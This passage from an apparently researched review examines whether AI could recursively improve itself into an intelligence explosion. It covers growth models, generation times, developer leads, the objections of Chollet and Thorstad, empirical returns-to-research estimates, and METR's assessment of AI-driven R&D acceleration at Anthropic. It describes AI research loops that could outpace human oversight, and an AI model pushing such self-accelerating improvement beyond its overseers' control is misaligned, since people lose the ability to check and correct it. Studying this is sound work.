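The third column is there because r has two meanings in this debate. In a 2025 analysis for the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use it for λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, as do Chan and colleagues. Both versions of r equal 1 when λ equals β, but they differ everywhere else. An r of 2 in Eth and Davidson's sense corresponds to an exponent of 1.3 here. Putting 2 into the basic equation would wrongly imply that each doubling takes half as long as the last, when it actually takes 81 percent as long.

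Computing power affects the pace but not the exponent. Doubling C makes research 52 percent faster at every level of A, but progress that was fading still fades. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* reaches the same conclusion with a different model. In that model, more spending or more researchers can produce rapid progress that doesn't feed on itself, so fast progress is poor evidence of compounding.

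Ord adds that this model describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, because the number of AI researchers keeps growing while their quality stays the same. Real AI systems could also become cleverer, so Ord treats the model as something like a lower limit on what might happen.

### Improvement comes in rounds

These equations all treat improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately sped up the search for the next one. In practice, a better AI system can't help develop the next one until someone has trained, tested and started using it. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that it determines whether infinite growth is possible even in theory.

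If r is 2, A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, the continuous equation reaches infinity after exactly one year. If the same improvement instead arrives once a year, each round adds A² to A, so after one year A is only 2. It then rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, more than three million. This growth is very fast, but A stays finite because a fixed generation time allows only a finite number of rounds before any given date, and each round adds a finite amount.

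Infinite growth by some date therefore requires infinitely many rounds before that date. Ord proves that this happens under exactly two conditions:

- The generation times must shrink fast enough that all of them together add up to a finite total.
- The gains must add up to an infinite total, though each gain can be smaller than the last.

The length of each round can shrink towards zero without meeting the first condition. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, about 12,000 of them fit into the first ten years, but the total time still grows without limit. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, the total never exceeds two years.

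Ord uses two extreme loops to show that even large gains per round can't take A to infinity in a finite time if the rounds shorten too slowly. In the first, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, round n takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A. The first loop never reaches infinity, while the second does after about 100 years. But if A starts at 1 in both, it has 620 digits after just over two years in the first loop and is only around 70 after 50 years in the second. Whether a model reaches infinity is therefore a poor guide to how dramatic its growth would be.

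The generation time matters more for ordinary, finite growth. *Recursive Criticality* calculates how quickly a small gain can multiply when it takes time to lead to better research. If each gain eventually produces two more of the same size and the loop takes six months, the effect can double no faster than every six months. Adding researchers brings the process closer to that limit but can't push it any further.

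AI development contains many improvement loops, some much faster than others. According to Ord, designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, improving a model's main training takes months, and rewriting the program around a model takes seconds. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so Ord expects their gains to run out soon if nothing else improves. In the experiments with self-modifying agents, the language model stayed the same and most of the gains came early, which fits this expectation.

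### Solomonoff's example, with and without a floor

The classic model of a shrinking generation time comes from Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Ord gives a simplified version in which AI systems do all the research needed to make computers faster. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months and the fourth takes three. The total is

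2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4 years

Ten doublings are complete about a day and a half before the end of the fourth year, and twenty are complete two minutes before it. No factory could work at that pace. Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings still take three years and nine months. Every later one takes three months, so speed increases 16-fold each year. After ten years, computers are about 540 million times as fast as at the start, compared with 32 times if every doubling had taken two years.

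The floor turns an accelerating process into steady exponential growth, but at eight times the original rate. Ord thinks something like this is plausible for AI. Progress would accelerate from exponential growth at human speed to exponential growth at machine speed, then flatten out as it approached some ceiling. The ceiling could be set by the best possible use of silicon chips, the limits of neural networks or a lack of suitable data, and any of these might be far below the limits of intelligence. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* therefore models both the returns to research and the distance to the limits of software.

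Solomonoff's own model was more conservative than the simplified version. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and would fall faster as AI researchers joined the human ones. How soon the equations reached infinity depended on spending. If a year's budget bought as much AI research capacity as the whole human community of computer scientists, they reached it in less than five years. With a hundredth of that budget, they took about 21 years. Cutting spending 100-fold made the wait only about five times longer, because most of the growth came from falling computing costs.

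Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally. He wrote that infinities in science usually show where the equations stop being valid. His weakest assumption, he wrote, was that computing costs would keep falling exponentially, since past declines had depended on inventions such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. He still thought a 100-fold increase in scientific capacity within about 11 years was very likely once AI had matched the computer science community.

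### Whether a lead grows

We can also use these models to work out whether a developer that is slightly ahead will stay slightly ahead. Suppose two developers follow exactly the same curve, but one started six months earlier. The follower always reaches each level six months after the leader, but the ratio of their capabilities can change a great deal. The table shows how many times as capable the leader is, using the same three curves as the first table.

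| Years since the leader started | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.23 | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 1.28 | 2.25 |
| 3.9 | 1.14 | 1.28 | 36 |

If r is below 1, the leader's advantage shrinks, because six months of progress makes less and less difference. If r is 1, the ratio between leader and follower stays the same. If r is above 1, the ratio grows without limit, and a lead that was barely noticeable in the first year becomes overwhelming in the fourth.

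A minimum generation time also limits the gap between developers. In Solomonoff's example, a six-month lead makes the leader's computers about 19 percent faster while doublings take two years. Once both developers reach the three-month minimum, six months allows two doublings, so the leader's computers are four times as fast. That ratio holds until the leader approaches a ceiling and the follower begins to catch up.

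All of this assumes that the follower has to repeat the leader's work. Solomonoff noted in 1985 that training the first very intelligent machine would be expensive but training the second would cost very little, because the first machine's memory could be copied to it. A follower that obtains the leader's trained model, through theft or publication, catches up immediately. Shared ideas reduce the lag more gradually, since the follower still has to build and test its own version.

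Sharing can also make progress compound across the whole field when it wouldn't within any single company. Suppose each gain of 10 points at one of two laboratories leads to a further 8 points there and 4 at the other. On its own, each laboratory's gains would shrink from 10 to 8 to 6.4 and eventually fade out. With sharing, a 10-point gain leads to 12 points across the two laboratories, then 14.4, and the gains keep growing. *Recursive Criticality* shows that this holds for any number of developers if enough of each improvement spreads. In its scenarios, the step from AI that broadly matches people to AI far beyond them takes about six years when laboratories keep their methods secret and under three when they share them. These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. The scattered, shared innovation that Hanson expected would keep laboratories closer in capability than secrecy would, but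 it could also make all of them faster.

A follower with more computing power can overtake the leader. In the equation with AI labour, extra computing power moves a developer along the same curve faster. If the follower has twice as much as the leader and λ is 0.6, it moves 52 percent faster and overtakes about a year and a half after the leader started, whatever the value of r. But if the leader earns more money from its better AI systems and buys more chips, it also moves faster, and the lag grows even when r is below 1. A lead in methods may therefore matter less than the computing power it helps the leader buy.

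### Chollet's objection: intelligence depends on its surroundings

The growth equations represent ability as a single number that an AI system can raise by working on itself. The computer scientist François Chollet rejected this picture in a 2017 essay, arguing that a person's abilities depend on the body, the environment and the culture they grow up in as well as the brain. He argued that someone with an exceptional brain who grew up without language or tools would achieve little. In his view, most of our ability to solve problems lies in civilisation as a whole, so making one brain or one machine more intelligent would not start an intelligence explosion. He added that scientists already use their results to build better tools, yet science seems to advance at a roughly steady pace even as the number of scientists grows rapidly.

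Much of this is compatible with the growth models. In Jones's equation, a growing number of researchers produces constant progress when β is large enough, so Chollet's point about science is a claim about β rather than a separate obstacle. The models also don't require a single mind to improve in isolation. In *Recursive Criticality*, a whole research system improves, including its people, chips, tests and procedures. AI systems already learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they start with a culture, and a company can run many copies that build on one another's work.

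The objection is stronger against the idea that AI would become better at everything. AI research is mostly digital, so AI systems can test changes quickly. Chan and colleagues expect progress in fields such as biology to depend more on slow and costly real-world feedback. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimizing AI research benchmarks, from broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and explain that the narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones.

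Chollet later defined intelligence as the ability to learn many new skills efficiently. Under that definition, a system that runs twice as many copies for the same money has not necessarily become more intelligent. Ord argues that even a system with unlimited computing power might not excel in areas where nothing can check its answers, because much recent progress has relied on training with automatic checks.

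### Thorstad's objection: growth rarely lasts

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed case against explosive growth. He accepts for the sake of argument that machines could approach human intelligence, but disputes that their intelligence would then grow exponentially or faster until they exceeded people by as much as people exceed mice.

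Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond. The easy fish are caught first, and those that remain are deeper and more cautious. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Better researchers, including AI ones, would still face this difficulty because the remaining problems are harder.

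The growth models account for this with β. Progress can still speed up if the drag is too weak to cancel the growth in AI labour, and one of Thorstad's own examples suggests that it may be. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times. This required an 18-fold rise in research effort, which is about four doublings, so each doubling of effort yielded about five doublings of transistors. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have sped up sharply despite the 18-fold fall in productivity. That didn't happen because the researchers were people, and better chips don't increase the number of people.

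Thorstad warns that even a slight drag becomes large over many rounds of improvement. This drag isn't a problem if λ and β stay constant, because AI labour also compounds over those rounds, but it becomes a problem if β rises as the easy ideas run out. In one version of the model in *Recursive Criticality*, difficulty rises without limit as a research approach nears exhaustion, so compounding always ends. A new approach could start it again, and even a brief period of compounding leaves AI permanently ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

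Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by pointing out that Turing was only somewhat more able than an average person, yet he produced a computer while the average person produced nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it can't show that high returns would last. Population growth illustrates the danger of extending such a trend. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which the world's population became infinite in 2026. As of late 2026, the population is a little over eight billion.

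Ord agrees that no measurement over a limited period can prove that growth will continue to infinity, because that depends on the whole curve. For the same reason, a period of slow growth can't rule out a later explosion. Ord still counts measured returns above the threshold as some evidence for an explosion, and returns below it as some evidence against.

Thorstad's case is strong against the extreme hypothesis he describes, which needs high returns over many factors of ten. It applies less to a shorter burst. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would take only a year, which Ord considers fast enough to be dangerous.

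### Which scale to use

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings. The number of transistors in the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

In the chess example, whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. Ord points out that a chess rating is a logarithm of playing strength, which determines the odds of winning. On the usual scale, a player who gains 400 points has ten times the odds of beating a given opponent. If a player's rating rises by 400 points every decade, the rating grows linearly but the odds grow exponentially, and neither scale is obviously the right one. Whether a quantity reaches infinity depends less on the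 choice of scale, because if it does, its logarithm does too.

Some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. If a machine becomes perfectly reliable at a set of tasks, the average time it runs before making a mistake becomes infinite, but its success rate on those tasks has only reached 100 percent, and it could still be unable to do anything else.

Models that define A as efficiency avoid much of this difficulty, because doubling A clearly means getting twice as much research work from the same chips. But they assume quantity can replace quality. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

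### Tasks that AI cannot do

If more workers can't replace better ones, the tasks AI systems can't do may hold back the rest. Thorstad puts the limit at a tenfold speed-up when a tenth of the work can't go any faster. A laboratory would reach that limit if AI did 90 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed.

A limit of ten is permanent only if the human share stays at 10 percent. In Tadepalli's model, better AI also takes over more tasks, which lets people concentrate on the ones that are left. Let h be the share of tasks that only people can do. With unlimited AI labour, research can be at most

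h^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the people could do alone. σ (sigma) measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. If it is zero, no task can make up for any other, and the limit is 1/h. That gives Thorstad's factor of 10 when people do 10 percent of the tasks, and 100 when they do 1 percent. If σ is 0.5, the limits are 100 and 10,000.

Progress in this model can keep speeding up even though AI never takes over every task, but only if efficiency improves and the share of tasks left to humans shrinks, both fast enough. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more research. If that is the only improvement, researchers eventually have almost unlimited help with some tasks but still have to wait for the others. If AI only learns to do more tasks, the same computing power has to cover all of them, leaving too little for each. The slower of the two improvements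 determines the long-run result.

Both conditions can be written in terms of λ and β. The efficiency condition is λη/β > 1, where η (eta) is the percentage by which AI labour grows when the general level of AI technology rises by 1 percent. If η is 1, λη/β reduces to Eth and Davidson's λ/β. The human-share condition is λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1, where μ (mu) is the percentage by which the human share shrinks for the same 1 percent rise. If λ is 0.6, β is 0.3 and σ is zero, μ must be above 0.5, which means that each doubling of the technology level must cut the human share by more than 29 percent, for example from 10 percent of tasks to less than 7.1 percent.

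Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of a feedback loop by multiplying the effects of its steps, so a loss at any step weakens the whole loop. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3, the exponent is 1.3, of which 0.7 is the direct effect of existing technology on research and 0.6 comes from AI labour. If a 1 percent gain in efficiency raised AI's contribution to research by only half a percent, perhaps because people had to check the results, the AI labour term would fall to 0.3. The exponent would then be exactly 1, and progress would no longer speed up.

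Experiments could weaken the loop in the same way. Tadepalli's model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power they need to test their ideas. A million AI researchers with enough computing power for a thousand experiments would spend most of their time waiting. Greater efficiency could reduce the computing power each experiment needs, but ideas for large models may have to be tested on large models. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software improvements alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is still unclear whether experiments have to grow this much.

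## Estimates of the returns to AI research

The returns to research are the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of total research effort. In most growth models, AI progress compounds after full automation only if these returns are above 1. Economists estimate them by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew.

### The economy and the chip industry

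The best-known estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. For the US economy as a whole, they measured progress by total factor productivity, the amount produced from given amounts of labour and capital. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports that productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives returns of 0.27, close to the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues reported. At 0.27, doubling productivity takes about 13 times as much research effort.

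Returns in the chip industry were far higher, at about 5 in Thorstad's example. Both fields needed more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress, but their returns differed by a factor of nearly 20, so neither figure is a good guide to AI software.

Even the figure for the whole economy is less certain than it looks. Bloom and colleagues left out some fields because they couldn't tell which research to count. The falling price of light, for example, depended on better generators as well as better bulbs. Erdil and colleagues also tested whether the estimated number of researchers helped to explain productivity, and couldn't rule out that it had no effect. Because the two series rise almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974, 67 years of data can separate the effect of ideas getting harder to find from that of duplicated work only about as well as three years could if the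 series were uncorrelated.

### Returns to software research

The best software data in that study come from Stockfish, a free chess program. Erdil and colleagues measured how much less computing a new version needs to play as well as an old one, and used the number of tests that developers ran each day as the research effort. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, so dividing the first by the second gives returns of 2.4, high enough for improvement to compound. But division is reliable only if both have grown steadily for a long time. When Erdil and colleagues instead fitted the full growth equation to 255 measurements of the program's strength, they got returns of 0.83, which implies that improvement would fade.

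They also studied four fields with much less data:

| Field | Simple division | Fuller estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 2.4 | 0.83 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Learning games from less practice | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Checking logical conditions | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

For each of the last four, Erdil and colleagues had only one measurement of progress, such as image recognition becoming twice as efficient every nine months between 2012 and 2022. They used the number of people publishing in the field as the research effort. They started with a wide range of possible returns, about 0.03 to 37, and used the single measurement to narrow it. This gives an estimate, but one measurement can't show whether the equation behind it is right.

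Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, relies most on the image recognition figure and concludes that returns are probably above 1. It also estimates that language models become twice as efficient about every six months, a compromise between eight months for training them and roughly four for running them. The four-month figure includes some savings from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson argue that such figures miss the most important progress, because new abilities have done more than lower costs to make AI useful.

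Their examples show how strongly the pace of improvement depends on the returns. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With returns of 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold within a year. With returns of 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last, and the whole series would finish in under three months if nothing else limited it.

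Several later estimates are also above 1, but they are not all independent. Davidson and Houlden use a central value of 1.2 and acknowledge that both their analysis and Eth and Davidson's draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates are 1.9 for language models (range 1.1 to 3.2) and 1.3 for image recognition (range 0.7 to 2.1). Chan and colleagues calculate that if returns stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

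### Whether experiments hold researchers back

Most of these estimates count researchers but not the computing power they use. If AI supplies a million extra researchers while the number of chips stays the same, the effect on progress depends on whether researchers and computing power are substitutes or complements.

Suppose a laboratory has ten researchers and enough chips for ten experiments a week. If every discovery takes one researcher and one experiment, researchers and experiments are perfect complements, and hiring 990 more researchers produces no more discoveries. But if the extra researchers can predict which experiments will fail, they can partly replace experiments, and the laboratory makes more discoveries with the same chips.

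The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero for perfect complements, and inputs count as substitutes when it is above 1. The table shows the factor by which research effort rises if the number of researchers grows and computing power stays fixed, in a standard model that gives both inputs equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times the researchers | A million times the researchers | Upper limit |
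|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | none |

Any value below 1 limits how much AI labour can speed up software progress, so the acceleration would eventually stop, but the limit can be high. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) uses the equivalent of 0.83 and finds that unlimited AI labour would make progress about 30 times as fast.

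Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that when chips become cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can use one in place of the other will buy many more chips per researcher. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

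In their first model, the inputs to research are researchers and raw computing power. As computing became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so the two inputs are strong substitutes and a shortage of computing power would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

The second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Researchers therefore became cheaper relative to experiments, yet their share of spending fell, which suggests that the companies couldn't easily substitute them for experiments. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable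 from zero. An elasticity of zero would make researchers and experiments perfect complements, so adding AI researchers would achieve almost nothing without more experiments.

The data don't show which model is right, partly because Whitfill and Wu couldn't observe how much computing the companies used for research. They assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs. The first estimate also depends heavily on how chip prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, the elasticity fell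 from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make researchers and computing power mild complements.

Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also need the most computing power to find and test, which favours Whitfill and Wu's second model. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, which counts against it. Although better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, this doesn't help in the second model, because the same algorithms also improve the largest models, and the experiments have to keep up with them. A steady improvement in how well small experiments predict the results of large ones would help.

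A fixed supply of computing power could lower the returns even if the elasticity is exactly 1. According to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), computing power may account for about two-thirds of research input. If only the other third can grow, the effective returns fall by a factor of three, which would reduce Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models from 1.9 to about 0.6.

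### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing between such models by asking how much one step in AI capability speeds up research, whatever the reason. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities, and the product must be above 1:

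- **Returns to research.** They use 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. The figure for effort combines growth in staff, at two to three times a year, with growth in chips, at about 3.3 times.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** They use 6.5, which means that the index rises by about 4.5 points for each doubling of efficiency. They infer this from how the index rises with training compute, on the assumption that better algorithms and more computing are interchangeable.
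- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the unknown, the percentage by which one more index point raises research productivity.

The threshold is 15 percent, since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1. Gaining one index point through better algorithms takes about 15 percent more efficiency, measured as a continuously compounded rate. With returns of 1, that requires about 15 percent more research effort. If a model that is one point better supplies this extra effort, the next point comes at least as quickly as the last. To meet the threshold, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

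To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies from that time didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of roughly 12-fold, so the feedback was too weak to sustain acceleration over this period.

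The fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from a survey in which staff judged their own productivity with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it "very likely to be an overestimate". Even if engineers were four times as productive, research wouldn't be four times as fast, because it also depends on experiments. In a July 2026 argument listed in the *Notes* of the evaluation group METR, Thomas Kwa says that coding agents make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. A twofold gain would be only about 4 percent per point.

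However, 9 percent is an average, and the effect seems to be growing. If productivity rose by half over the first eight points and reached four times its original level after the next eight, the effect would be about 5 percent per point in the first half and 12 percent in the second. The latest models could therefore be much closer to the threshold than the average suggests.

The threshold is also uncertain, mostly because nobody knows how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. The table shows how the threshold varies across these estimates if research effort still triples each year.

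| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42 percent |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18 percent |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15 percent |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13 percent |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7 percent |

At the highest estimate, the 9 percent effect would already be enough. But the estimates differ in scope. The lowest covers only the main training of small models, while the highest also includes the later stages of training.

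The threshold would be higher if research effort grew faster than assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out because they think such work is still a small part of research spending. The threshold would also be higher if many algorithmic improvements help only larger models, because a company with a fixed number of chips would gain less from them.

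A second method doesn't rely on self-reported productivity. Estimates of the trade-off between better models and more copies suggest that one index point is worth about as much as 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, the effect on total research depends on the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. For one point to increase total research by 15 percent, that share would have to be between half and all of the spending. It is probably much lower today, which supports the conclusion that the feedback is still below the threshold. But companies don't publish the share, and the trade-off estimates date from 2023.

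### Efficiency and capability

The model in Tadepalli's October 2026 paper requires AI to become both cheaper to run and able to do a growing share of research tasks. The paper uses the available data to estimate the returns for each separately, and both returns have to be above 1.

The efficiency returns are the rate of algorithmic progress divided by the growth rate of research staff. Tadepalli combines four estimates of algorithmic progress into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold. This gives returns of 1.07, with a 95 percent range of 0.45 to 2.52.

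The capability returns are harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software rather than computing power. On METR's set of 96 tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining work. These figures give capability returns of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

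Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with input values drawn from their plausible ranges. In 49 percent of them, both returns were above 1. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations, which makes it the more likely obstacle. The 49 percent depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose and on the model being right, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

The rate of efficiency progress affects the outcome more than any other input. No simulation in the fifth with the slowest progress produced an explosion, while 85 percent of those in the fifth with the fastest progress did. Knowing this rate exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

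The capability result depends on whether METR's tasks resemble AI research. Real research may include a larger share of very long tasks, so each doubling of the horizon would automate less of it. The capability returns fall to about 1.4 at the bottom of Tadepalli's range for how much each doubling automates, and to a similar level if extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another. Under both assumptions, they fall to about 0.5.

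The efficiency result depends on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli counts only staff, whereas Cunningham and colleagues also count chips and conclude that effort tripled each year. With their figure, the efficiency returns would be about 0.84 instead of 1.07. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so even a simulation in which both returns are above 1 may be too optimistic.

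### Why past data are a weak guide

All these estimates use data from a period when people did most of the research. A million copies of one model may have many of the same ideas, so they could duplicate more work than a million people would. They might also share results much faster. Data on human researchers can't show which effect would be stronger.

Staff, chips and algorithmic efficiency also grew together, so it's hard to tell what caused the progress. If most of it came from larger experiments, dividing progress by the growth in staff overstates the researchers' contribution, and adding AI researchers without more chips would achieve less than expected. Even a reliable estimate of the returns wouldn't be enough to tell how fast progress would accelerate. Returns of 2 could mean that each doubling takes 19 percent less time than the last, or only 7 percent less if researchers duplicate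 more of one another's work and the difficulty of finding new ideas rises more slowly.

Experiments inside AI companies could separate these causes. A company could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more computing power, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead. An even cheaper method is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling both would make a team 60 percent faster but doubling the researchers alone only 5 percent, computing power would be the main constraint. The answers would be guesses, but they would come from people who decide how to allocate staff and computing power.

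A company could measure how much a better model helps by randomly assigning researchers either its newest model or the previous one. Most studies compare working with AI to working without it, which doesn't show how much each further improvement adds. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also proposes testing how much software progress comes from better training data, and how the value of new algorithms changes with model size.

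Companies could supply some of the missing information without running any experiments. They could publish how much computing their recent models took to train, which outsiders have had to guess for most models since 2024, and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report this breakdown of spending. Without it, OpenAI's 100-fold increase is hard to interpret, because it could mean that internal coding models went from 0.01 percent of its research computing to 1 percent, or from 0.5 percent to 50 percent.

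## What has been observed inside AI companies

Outsiders usually have to judge an AI company's research from its released models and public statements. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, the evaluation group that measures time horizons, study its internal records to assess whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far on that question, although Anthropic removed much of the supporting material before publication.

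### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two to three full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic on the investigation, between mid-August and late October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data included scores for unreleased models, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

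METR's main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

This is a bigger change than it may sound, because each extra point on the index takes a larger absolute improvement than the last. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before. If the conversion that Cunningham and colleagues use for Epoch's index also holds for Anthropic's, every 4.5 points corresponds to a doubling of training compute. Fifteen points a year would then be equivalent to multiplying training compute by ten each year without improving methods, and 29 points to multiplying it by nearly 90.

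The estimate depends on how METR does the analysis. Alternative choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which could exaggerate the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which could make the comparison misleading.

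METR's overall conclusion, based partly on evidence it could not publish, is that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. At 1.3 times the earlier pace, a year's worth of progress would take a little over nine months. At 3 times, it would take four months.

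METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but says this judgement is substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. The 80 percent is AI's share of the increase in speed, not its share of the research work. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, the other factors alone would have raised it to about 1.2.

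Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR writes that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Outsiders can examine the index scores but not the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure, which matters more for recursive self-improvement.

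*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though it accepts free use of their models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticizes a company's redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

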